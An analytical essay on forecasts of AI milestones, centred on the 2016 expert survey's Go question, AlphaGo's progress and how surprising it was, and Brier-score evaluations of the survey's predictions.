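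The source of the 2027 date is unknown. In the text of the paper's later version, dated May 2018, 2027 is the forecast for truck driving, not Go. The paper converts waiting times into dates by counting from 2016, so 9.6 years for high-school essays becomes 2026. By the same method, 17.6 years for Go becomes 2034.

A revision between the paper's May 2017 and 2018 versions is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Robotics Law Journal's June 2017 article gives the same dates as the 2018 version for translation, essays, trucks, shop work, bestsellers and surgery. It would be odd if only the Go forecast had changed.

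Perhaps the writer copied the date for trucks by mistake or misread the paper's chart. Or the survey may have been confused with a popular claim about AlphaGo. Hassabis (2026) repeats that claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, where he writes that AlphaGo's win came "a decade before many experts thought possible". A decade after 2017 is 2027. But the claim is about what experts thought before AlphaGo, so a survey from May and June 2016 can't support it.

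The mistake may have begun before the Robotics Law Journal article. Its writer also argues that forecasts of about 40 years are suspicious because 40 years is roughly the length of a career. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* attributes the same theory to an MIT Technology Review article, which Business Insider reposted, and reports no evidence for the theory. If the claim about Go also came from that article, it probably reached a large audience. The survey paper was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to the analytics company Altmetric.

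Other reporters got the question right. AI Impacts notes that ZDNet drew attention to the equal number of practice games. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* printed the whole question and the figure of 17.6 years. Reporters could find both the condition and the number in the appendix.

The survey question limited how much training the AI could have, and AlphaGo's training was about 2,000 times over the limit. This defeats the best defence of the inaccurate stories, which is that Lee Sedol was not the top-ranked player, so defeating "the best Go players" was arguably still an open milestone when the researchers answered. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, only in May 2017, and this is presumably the victory that InsideHook had in mind.

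### Has anyone met the milestone?

Programs can now defeat the best players easily. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes games in which the Chinese program FineArt gives professionals a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 or 19 points, and still wins around 90% of the time. The games are casual, with a minute for each move, but the margin is so large that a much weaker program could still beat the best players on equal terms.

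The limit on training is the hard part. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned very quickly and without any human games, so it might seem to have met this limit. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that it reached an Elo rating of more than 4,000 after three days, when Ke Jie's was about 3,700. (A 300-point lead in Elo rating predicts winning about 85% of the time.) After 40 days, a larger version had reached almost 5,200.

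But the survey limited the number of training games, not the number of days. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in those first three days, roughly a twentieth of the survey's estimate for AlphaGo but still about 100 times as many as Lee had played in his life.

There seems to be no public demonstration of a program that beat the best players within the limit on practice. The milestone may already have been met anyway, because it requires only that a leading laboratory could do this within a year. Once AlphaGo had won, laboratories had little reason to spend a year winning again with less practice. Given how much AI has improved since, one of them might well be able to do it now. The only ways to settle the question are to try it or to judge what a laboratory could do.

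#### What counts as a game

The question doesn't define training on a game, so it is also unclear what a program would have to do. The original AlphaGo began by studying about 30 million moves by expert players. A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so these came from about 150,000 games. If studying a game counts, AlphaGo had trained on about three times Lee's total before it played its first game.

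The survey's figure for Lee includes only games he played, although professionals also study many games by other people. It would be fair to count only the games a program plays, too, but a laboratory could then train a new program on millions of records of games between existing programs, without letting it play any. If that program beat everyone, it would satisfy the wording, even though it had learned from far more Go than any person ever has.

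Thinking ahead creates a similar problem. Lee imagines sequences of moves before he chooses one, and nobody would count each sequence as a game. A program can simulate a game to the end and learn from the result. If simulated games don't count either, the limit barely restricts the program.

Systems pretrained on other data are even harder to judge against the milestone. A modern language model has probably read Go textbooks, commentaries and many game records, and its developers may not know how many. If such a model then practised for 40,000 games and beat the world's best player, whether it had met the milestone would depend on how many of the game records it had read count as training games, and on whether the milestone allows any other training data.

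Some of the survey's other questions explicitly allow training on related tasks. A system learning an unfamiliar computer game "may train on other games", and one learning to translate a new language could have training data for other languages. The Go question includes no such permission. Taken literally, "training only on" a number of games might even rule out training on anything except Go. That seems too strict, since Lee had also learned plenty of other things before he became a champion. In 2016 the strongest Go programs learned from Go alone, so the authors may not have thought they needed to specify whether other training was allowed.

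The most sensible interpretation is probably to allow any training data that isn't Go and to count every complete game the system has played or read. A laboratory would then have to remove most Go game records from a language model's training data before it could show that the model had met the milestone. No laboratory appears to have done this, so on this interpretation the milestone is possibly feasible but still undemonstrated.

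### What to check in a milestone's wording

The mistakes about Go are easy to make with other milestones, and the same survey has several examples.

When a forecast is given as a number of years, readers need to know when it was made. Lubin copied the Go question accurately, but gave the forecasts as waiting times without mentioning that the survey was from 2016. Readers would naturally have counted from the day they read the article, which makes every forecast seem later than it was. The difference is small for Go, but large for the survey's forecast that AI could win the World Series of Poker within 3.6 years.

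One achievement can become several different milestones, depending on limits on resources such as playing time. The survey had two questions about Atari video games. In one, an AI had to outperform professional game testers on every game without game-specific knowledge, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 8.8 years. In the other, it had to outperform novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of play, and the forecast gave this a 50% chance within 6.6 years. According to a note, an existing program already beat professional testers on 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of play. "AI beats people at Atari" could describe either of the forecast milestones or this existing result.

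The comparison group is just as easy to leave out, and the survey paper's own abstract does so. It lists translation among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", and gives the date as 2024. But the question was about translation "about as good as" that of someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The caption to the paper's timeline is further off, because it describes every milestone as matching or surpassing human experts or professionals. A professional translator who read only the abstract or the caption would have expected AI to be a much stronger competitor by 2024 than the surveyed researchers had forecast.

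Under a feasibility clause, a milestone may be met before anyone demonstrates it. In another of the survey's questions, an AI had to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it" onto the New York Times best-seller list. Strictly, nobody has to publish or buy the book. The clause keeps a forecast from failing merely because no one was interested in the task, but makes the outcome harder to check. If someone does publish such a book, a laboratory could probably have produced one earlier.

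A short label can leave out all of these conditions. Grace and colleagues chose the milestones in their chart, including Go, partly by whether a short label could describe them accurately. Their table uses "Go (same training as human)", a good five-word summary. If a writer drops the words in brackets, only "Go" remains, which by mid-2016 sounded like a milestone AI had already reached.

#### Math research and AI researchers

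The labels "math research" and "AI researcher" have also caused confusion. In the paper's combined forecasts, the 50% date was 43.4 years away for "math research" and about 86 years away for "AI researcher". Readers could easily conclude that the respondents thought their own work was much harder to automate than mathematics.

Grace warned against this conclusion when the team released the results, writing that "the '-er' is all-important". "Math research" was the task of routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals, including thinking of the theorems, with no condition about cost. "AI researcher" was an occupation, and machines had to do all of it better and more cheaply than people. Grace's point is that if the survey had included the occupation of "math researcher", its date should have been later than the date for the task.

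On the same day as that warning, Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, joked that AI researchers had picked AI research, which they expected to be automated in about 80 years, as the most "quintessentially human" item on the list. AI research did come last among the four named occupations, after truck drivers, shop workers and surgeons. But Alexander also ranked it against tasks such as proving theorems and writing a bestseller, which the survey had asked about separately and with different conditions. He then suggested that researchers understand the complexity of their own work better than that of a novelist's work. That may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it.

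The raw answers make the ranking look even less reliable. Among respondents who named years, the median time until a 50% chance was 50 years for both proving theorems and replacing AI researchers. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 50 years was 40% for proving theorems and 10% for replacing researchers. The apparent difference in difficulty therefore depends heavily on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities, as well as on the difference between a task and a job.

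## Whether AlphaGo's victory was a surprise

The inaccurate stories about the 2016 survey were one version of a more common claim, that AlphaGo won at Go about ten years earlier than experts expected. To check this claim, we need to know which experts made forecasts, exactly what they forecast, and when.

An outcome is surprising relative to a particular earlier forecast, and more so the lower the probability that forecast gave it. A forecast that names only a single year doesn't include that probability. Someone who says "about ten years" might think the chance of success within two years is 2%, or 20%.

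Whether AlphaGo's victory was a surprise also depends on which match is meant. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. People who made forecasts in December 2015 did not yet know about Fan's defeat.

### Forecasts made before AlphaGo

The longest forecast comes from The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), in which Piet Hut said it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut was an astrophysicist and a fan of the game, not an AI researcher. None of the programmers in the article gave a date. After Lee's defeat, Tech Insider (2016) reported that "AI experts" of the 1990s had thought the feat could take until 2100 or longer, but it quoted only Hut's forecast.

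Go programs were weak in 1997. At the end of that year, the leading program played three professional trainees in Taiwan, with an 11-stone head start in each game, and beat two of them. Amateur ranks run from 30-kyu, for beginners, up to 1-kyu, and then from 1-dan upwards, with each rank worth about one handicap stone. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasting strength of computer Go programs*, the 11-stone handicap corresponds to a strength of about 6-kyu, a middling amateur.

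David Levy is a better example of a surprised expert. He had worked on game-playing programs for most of his life and had correctly predicted 1997 as the year a chess program would first beat a reigning world champion. For Go, he had long predicted around 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote between Fan's defeat and Lee's, he admits he was wrong. He had thought programmers could not make rapid progress because strong players could not explain why one position was better than another. He had also not expected Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to take on Go.

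#### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery held a conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which about 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. During one panel, a moderator asked when computers would win at Go and counted down in steps of ten years. Only one person in the audience chose less than ten years, and others laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

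This show of hands was a poor way to find out what the world's best computer scientists thought, although people sometimes cite it as a striking failure of foresight on their part. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had just told the audience that almost everyone at a chess championship around 1980 had been too optimistic about when computers would beat the world champion. Many people never raised a hand, and those who did seem to have interpreted "50 years" differently, since it could mean "within 50 years" or "about 50 years from now".

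The audience was still too pessimistic. Some of those who chose ten years may have expected success somewhat sooner, but the video doesn't suggest that many people thought it was close. Few people in the audience worked on Go, so this is weak evidence about the expectations of those who did.

#### Where "at least a decade" came from

The claim about ten years appears in DeepMind's own paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, where Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write that people had believed victory over a professional to be "at least a decade away". They cite works from 2000, 2002 and 2014, but a prediction made in 2000 that the feat was at least a decade away would have been correct.

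Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the work from 2000, and Martin Müller, who wrote the one from 2002, published a more recent view with Kishimoto in *Go-bot, go* (2014). They said that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, without giving a date.

The remaining citation is a Wired article in which Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading Go program Crazy Stone, thought such a victory might take another ten years. This is an expert forecast, but it comes from only one person.

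The claim then grew as people repeated it. Silver and Hassabis (2016) say in the company's announcement, *AlphaGo*, that experts had expected to wait at least ten years for a computer to beat one of the world's "elite group" of professionals. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* refers to a "champion". But Fan was only the European champion, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* puts him among the top 600 to 700 players in the world. Lee's defeat, not Fan's, contradicted those who thought no computer would beat an elite player for another decade.

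Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about ten years. He did not say how likely this pace was to continue.

#### People who expected it sooner

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the match against Lee, describes several more optimistic forecasts. In 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long it would take to develop superhuman Go programs. Bowling said five years at most. Another researcher, Alex Champandard, recalled that game AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

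In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the improvement in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage calls this one year off, which is fair if they did so by defeating Lee, but it was two years off if they did so only by defeating Ke Jie.

Go players made guesses too. In a 2011 forum discussion, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (yoyoma), one participant thought better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. In *Provocative Question*, from March 2012, Althofer asked other players about several milestones, and one estimated that a program would first beat a professional without a handicap in about ten years.

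The table lists the forecasts in order. They are for slightly different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | A computer beats humans | Perhaps 2097 or later |
| Levy, games programmer | From the 1990s | World-champion level | About 2035 |
| Yamashita, by extrapolation | 2011 | Better than the best humans | 2015 |
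| Forum user | 2011 | Better than humans | Perhaps 2021 |
| Forum user | 2012 | First even win against a professional | About 2022 |
| Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Victory over top players | About 2024 |
| Bostrom, by extrapolation | 2014 | Victory over the world champion | About 2024, if the trend continued |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | Grandmaster level | "Eventually" |
| Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | Superhuman play | 2020 at the latest |

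Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go, and believed the claim that victory was far off was based on cherry-picked opinions. Quoting only Bowling and Yamashita would also be cherry-picking. Bowling's answer is also weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because Brundage reported it after the news about Fan.

### What the trend implied

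Forecasts that extrapolated the strength of Go programs depended heavily on which years the forecaster used, even though this method sounds more objective than asking for opinions.

On computer-go.info's scale, the best professionals are equivalent to an amateur 9-dan. The site rates the leading program of 1997 at about 6-kyu. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that the program Zen ranked 1-dan in 2009 and 5-dan in 2012 on KGS, a popular Go server. By 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone had reached 6-dan. The table shows when a straight line through two of these points reaches 9-dan.

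| Years used | Change in rank | Ranks gained per year | Date of reaching 9-dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2012 | 6-kyu to 5-dan | 0.67 | 2018 |
| 2009–2012 | 1-dan to 5-dan | 1.33 | 2015 |
| 2012–2015 | 5-dan to 6-dan | 0.33 | 2024 |

Yamashita's forecast of four years and Coulom's of ten were both reasonable readings of the same history, since Yamashita made his during a period of rapid improvement and Coulom made his during a slowdown. Yamashita's success also involved some luck, because programs fell behind the trend he relied on before AlphaGo caught up with it.

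Bostrom's estimate of a decade is harder to reconstruct. At one dan a year, a program of 5-dan or 6-dan strength would have needed only three or four years to reach 9-dan on this scale. He may have thought that the gap between strong amateurs and the world champion was wider than this scale implies.

These calculations are rough because they combine ranks from different systems, and KGS ranks came mostly from fast games, in which programs did better. The hardware also varied widely. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan used 1,202 central processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly.

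Progress had also resumed before anyone outside DeepMind heard about AlphaGo. Programmers began trying neural networks for Go in late 2014. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which climbed two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5-dan. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan. Someone extrapolating from 5-dan in 2012 and 7-dan in early 2016 would have expected 9-dan in about 2020.

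### How AlphaGo worked

Go is hard for computers because there are too many possible games for a program to examine them all, and because it is difficult to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 legal moves and a game of 80 moves in chess.

Since about 2006, the best Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, the program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, one move wins 73% of these games and another wins 54%. The program spends more time on moves that do well, so its estimates for the important moves improve.

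AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong amateurs on KGS, and it predicted 57% of their moves, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the moves that led to wins. The copy soon won more than 80% of its games against the original. DeepMind used this stronger network to generate 30 million more games and trained the value network to predict the winner from one position in each. The researchers used only one position per game because, when they used whole games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

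During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead, favoring moves that the policy network rated as likely and moves it had not yet explored much. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. After thousands of these simulations, it played the move it had explored most. AlphaGo used the policy network that imitated people, which worked better in this search than the stronger one, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

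In Althofer's 2012 discussion, one player argued that programs would need a new approach to reach solid professional strength, because nobody had found a good way to evaluate positions. AlphaGo's value network later provided one. The player was right about what was missing, but could not tell from that when someone would find it.

### How big the jump was

Silver and colleagues measured the strength of programs with Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. If *A* has a rating of *E*<sub>A</sub> and *B* has a rating of *E*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that *A* wins is:

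1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>B</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

If *A* is 200 points ahead, the power of ten is 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.316. The probability is therefore 1 / 1.316, or 76%, which is about three wins in four. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant *e* in place of 10. This must be a slip, since it would give 62% for 200 points and would not match the 79% that they themselves give for 230 points.)

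The table shows some of the ratings from their paper. On the same scale, Fan Hui's was 2908.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 |
| AlphaGo with a second GPU | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 |
| AlphaGo on one full machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
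| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, a gap of more than five amateur ranks. Brundage argues that this gap exaggerates the progress in AI, because AlphaGo also had far more hardware, data and effort behind it than its rivals.

#### Hardware

Brundage had already proposed in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) tracking several states of the art, such as the best performance with a small computer and the best with a huge one. Comparing Crazy Stone with the largest AlphaGo mixes these two measures. With one GPU, AlphaGo's rating was only a little higher than Crazy Stone's.

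The 252-point difference between those two still means that AlphaGo would be expected to win 81% of their games, even though it had only two seconds per move and Crazy Stone had five. Judging by the table, the cluster also seems to have mattered less than Brundage implies. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while adding another 278 GPUs and 1,872 CPUs raised it by 430. With two GPUs, AlphaGo would have beaten Crazy Stone about 99% of the time.

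The cluster did help AlphaGo against Fan. AlphaGo on one full machine was about as strong as he was, while the cluster version that played him had a 79% chance of winning each game. So better algorithms explain most of AlphaGo's lead over other programs, and hardware helps explain why it beat a professional in 2015 rather than somewhat later.

Another experiment supports this. On one machine, AlphaGo was rated 2890 with both networks and 1457 with neither. The weaker version had no use for the GPUs, so the comparison is not quite even, but hardware alone could hardly explain a gap of more than 1,400 points. However, DeepMind needed about a month on 50 GPUs to train the networks, which a hobbyist in 2015 would have struggled to afford.

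#### Data and effort

AlphaGo's policy network first learned by imitating human games. When Brundage was writing, nobody knew whether AlphaGo could have become as strong without them. If it couldn't, the method would be less useful for problems that lack a similar record of human examples.

DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including computer Go experts, while most rival programs had only one or two developers. Brundage thinks we should expect progress when a large group of very good researchers works on a problem, so some of AlphaGo's lead reflects Google's decision to pay for them. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go and achieved the same result.

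The adjustment for effort is probably the most important one for forecasters. Coulom and Levy were judging a field of small teams, and the trend they saw didn't account for a large team joining. Champandard's experts had the better forecast because they said progress would be faster if a company like Google made a serious attempt. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely such an attempt was.

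#### What AlphaGo Zero settled

DeepMind answered the question about data with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That version had an Elo rating of 3,739, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

AlphaGo Zero also needed much less hardware during play, running on four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while the version that beat Lee had used 48. It had a single network and used no quick simulated games or hand-designed features. Superhuman Go therefore did not require human games or a huge cluster.

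AlphaGo Zero's success without human games doesn't mean they were unnecessary in 2015. AlphaGo Zero used better algorithms, which DeepMind developed after two more years of work, and the original AlphaGo might not have beaten Fan Hui without human games. We also still need to adjust for effort, since much the same team built AlphaGo Zero.

#### Thirty years or five months

AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of human beginners to surpassing the best human. The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs played better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and better than the best human in about 2017. The date they passed beginners is uncertain because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and their ratings are informed guesses.

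Its choice of 2017 is cautious, since winning a short match doesn't prove that a player is stronger. But AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the program that had defeated Ke Jie. If that program would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would have beaten him more than half the time.

Programs crossed the last part of the range much faster. Brundage puts Lee's rating at around 3500. AlphaGo rose from 3140 in October 2015 to about 3739 in March 2016, going from well below Lee to well above him in five months. Professionals' ratings are close together, so a quickly improving program won't stay among them for long. Someone who watched only matches against professionals would have seen a sudden leap and missed the three decades of fairly steady improvement before it.

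### What forecasters expected before the match against Lee

By the end of January 2016 it was public that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Fan, but Lee was much stronger. The October version of AlphaGo was rated 3140 and Lee about 3500, which would have given AlphaGo an 11% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning a best-of-five match. DeepMind's engineers acknowledged that this version would have lost. The version that played Lee was rated 3739, which would have given it about a 94% chance of winning the match. These figures assume that ratings from games between programs apply to games against people, but they show that the result depended almost entirely on how much AlphaGo had improved since October, which only DeepMind could test.

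Most Go players doubted that AlphaGo had improved enough to beat Lee Sedol. In the forum poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo and 10 thought it was too close to call. Lynn, writing after the second game, reported that the top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory.

Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. He extrapolated from the relationship between hardware and Elo ratings in DeepMind's paper, and found that the match's longer thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to around Lee's level. He had to assume that extra computing power would keep helping as much as before. He also noticed that Hassabis, who knew how the current version performed against the old one, seemed confident.

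#### The dispute over the records

Years later, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the match as a case where superforecasters had failed to foresee sudden progress in AI. He recalled that they had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had agreed and bet money on it.

The day before the first game, forecasters on the public website Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, a figure that had been fairly stable since early February. The forecast on Metaculus was 64%. In a best-of-five match, 65% corresponds to about a 58% chance of winning each game, so these forecasters considered AlphaGo a slight favourite, and its victory should not have surprised them much.

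Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98%, which could make the victory seem more expected than it was. The question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo had won the first two games.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on these websites, and that he had meant superforecasters. As an example, he linked to a discussion in which a Good Judgment Open user gave AlphaGo a 5% chance, arguing that it still played like a computer and that five or six months was too little time to close the gap. In another exchange on the site, a forecaster estimated about 8%.

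So some forecasters were very sceptical, and Yudkowsky may well be remembering them accurately. But a few comments can't show what superforecasters believed as a group. On Metaculus, quite a few people chose 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters chose a higher figure. Unless someone publishes the superforecasters' forecasts separately, the records don't support his figure of 20%.

Others defended Yudkowsky's broader argument by pointing to another Metaculus question about Go, which covered only 2016. Its forecast seems to have risen from about 20% to about 90% when news of AlphaGo's win over Fan came out in January. On this view, AlphaGo did surprise forecasters, and Yudkowsky only misremembered which match had changed their minds.

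This is a good reply, but a 20% chance of success in a single year doesn't imply that forecasters thought success was far away. If the chance were 20% every year, the chance of success within three years would be about 50%. The jump to 90% shows that forecasters had not expected success so soon, but not that they had expected to wait a decade.

### Who was surprised, and by what

AlphaGo won about eight years earlier than Coulom had expected and almost twenty years earlier than Levy had, and both knew the subject well. But nobody had surveyed AI experts, and some of the people whose views we know expected success by 2020, so it would be wrong to say that experts in general expected to wait another ten years. The claim that they expected to wait a century has even less support, since it rests on one astrophysicist's remark.

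AlphaGo's defeat of Fan surprised forecasters more than its defeat of Lee. Go professionals were more surprised by Lee's defeat, perhaps because they judged AlphaGo by its October games. Those games were good evidence about the October version, but they were five months old by the time AlphaGo played Lee.

After AlphaGo won the first two games, many forecasters went from underestimating it to overestimating it. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* records a forecast of only 25%, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance of winning each game, but Lee won the fourth game.

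## How milestone forecasts are scored, and how the 2016 forecasts turned out

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game didn't prove Metaculus wrong. To judge forecasters fairly, we have to score many of their forecasts together.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over their forecasts, and lower is better.

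Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 5% chance. If AI reaches it in time, the forecast scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025. If not, it scores 0.05², or 0.0025. Lower scores are better. If she gives 5% to each of 20 milestones and AI reaches one, her average is only 0.0475, because the large penalty is rare. If AI reaches three, her average is 0.1375, and she would have done better to say 15% each time, which would have averaged 0.1275.

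More generally, if the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is and is largest when *p* is 50%. Forecasters therefore tend to score worse on toss-ups than on near-certainties, so comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is misleading. Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, and someone who picks percentages at random averages about 0.33.

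### Why it is hard to say whether AI has met a milestone

To score milestone forecasts, someone must first decide which events happened, and the arithmetic after that is easy. The decision is unusually hard for the 2016 survey because its feasibility clause depends on what a laboratory could do within a year if it tried, which no outsider can observe.

A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without one, so someone who relies on public evidence will tend to rule too many milestones unmet. Because a task counts as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, something a laboratory first does in November 2026 was already feasible in June 2026. A ruling that a task was not feasible in June 2026 therefore can't be final before June 2027, and even then it is convincing only if somebody tried to do it.

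Angry Birds, a video game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, is the hardest milestone to score. The researchers who named years were 90% confident that AI would be able to beat the best players by 2022, but it still hadn't in 2023. The game looks well suited to reinforcement learning because each shot gets a clear score, but no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt. One of them could probably have succeeded within a year. If so, the forecast was right, but nobody can show that without a serious attempt.

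### Two scorings from 2023

Two writers scored the survey's 32 task forecasts in 2023, both using the answers of the people who named years. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. To allow for the feasibility clause, he compared this count with the researchers' forecasts for a year earlier, about five and a half years after the survey.

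He also rounded the forecasts down. For example, he treated the chance of reaching a milestone within five and a half years as 10% if the median researcher gave it a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. The table shows his score, reconstructed from his rulings.

| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
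| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the score for forecasting 50% every time. But giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI met, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace about right. The score is much weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. The rounding may hide some of what they knew, though, since it turns a 45% forecast into a 10% one.

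Levermore tested whether different dates would have scored better. The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer. He concludes that the researchers were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic overall. This test is sensitive to the rounding too. Five of the seven forecasts in the 50% group reached 50% after 5 or 5.5 years, so a small delay turns them into forecasts of 10%.

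He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, which he took as a sign that the researchers had some idea which areas would progress fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and it seems to have scored worse than average by chance. With his rounding, the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander used a simpler test: whether AI met each milestone before or after the researchers' 50% date. He counted six early and six late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His table seems to show seven or eight late, depending on whether half a year counts as late, but that is still fairly balanced.

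The balance is less impressive than it sounds, because all six milestones reached early had a 50% date of 2026, and none with earlier dates were reached early. The researchers were mostly too optimistic about the tasks they thought were close and too pessimistic about some they thought were ten years away. Part of this pattern comes from counting in 2023, when a milestone dated 2026 could be early or undecided but not late.

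Alexander also notes that the researchers' 90% ranges failed only once, for Angry Birds. But only three milestones had passed their 90% date by then, so the failure rate was one in three.

#### Disputed rulings

Alexander and Levermore disagree about one milestone, writing a history essay that would get high marks at an American high school. Alexander ruled that AI could do this by 2023, while Levermore thought the evidence was not yet good enough, since teachers had given some of ChatGPT's essays poor marks. If Levermore had counted the milestone as met, his Brier score for the researchers would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24, removing most of the researchers' advantage over someone who always said 50%.

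StarCraft II is a fast strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. The milestone was to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, using a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but it didn't beat the very best, and it didn't work from video. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and without that limit it might have beaten anyone. Levermore first counted this milestone as met but later changed his mind. Because the forecast was 50%, the score was the same either way.

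The Python milestone was to write a simple sorting program, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models could write such programs by 2021, but they had read many of them during training. Whether that violates "given only" depends on whether the phrase covers training or just the task instructions. The Go question, which limits practice games, has a similar problem.

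#### The respondents who forecast the past

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same 32 tasks as in 2016, including any that Grace and colleagues thought AI could already do. The new respondents thought some of those tasks were still years away. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and Alexander and two other judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027.

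The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and so interpreted the question as asking for something harder. But that can't explain why they put five other milestones between four and ten years away, when ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the current year. If so, forecasts made six years apart should give dates six years apart. The median date moved three years later, halfway between a six-year shift and no change. On this view, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because "five to ten years" happened to be about right when they said it.

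This explanation is plausible, and it fits the otherwise strange fact that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks moved to later dates after 2016, while AI was improving quickly. It also means that a good score for the 2016 survey is weak evidence about whether to trust the 2022 one.

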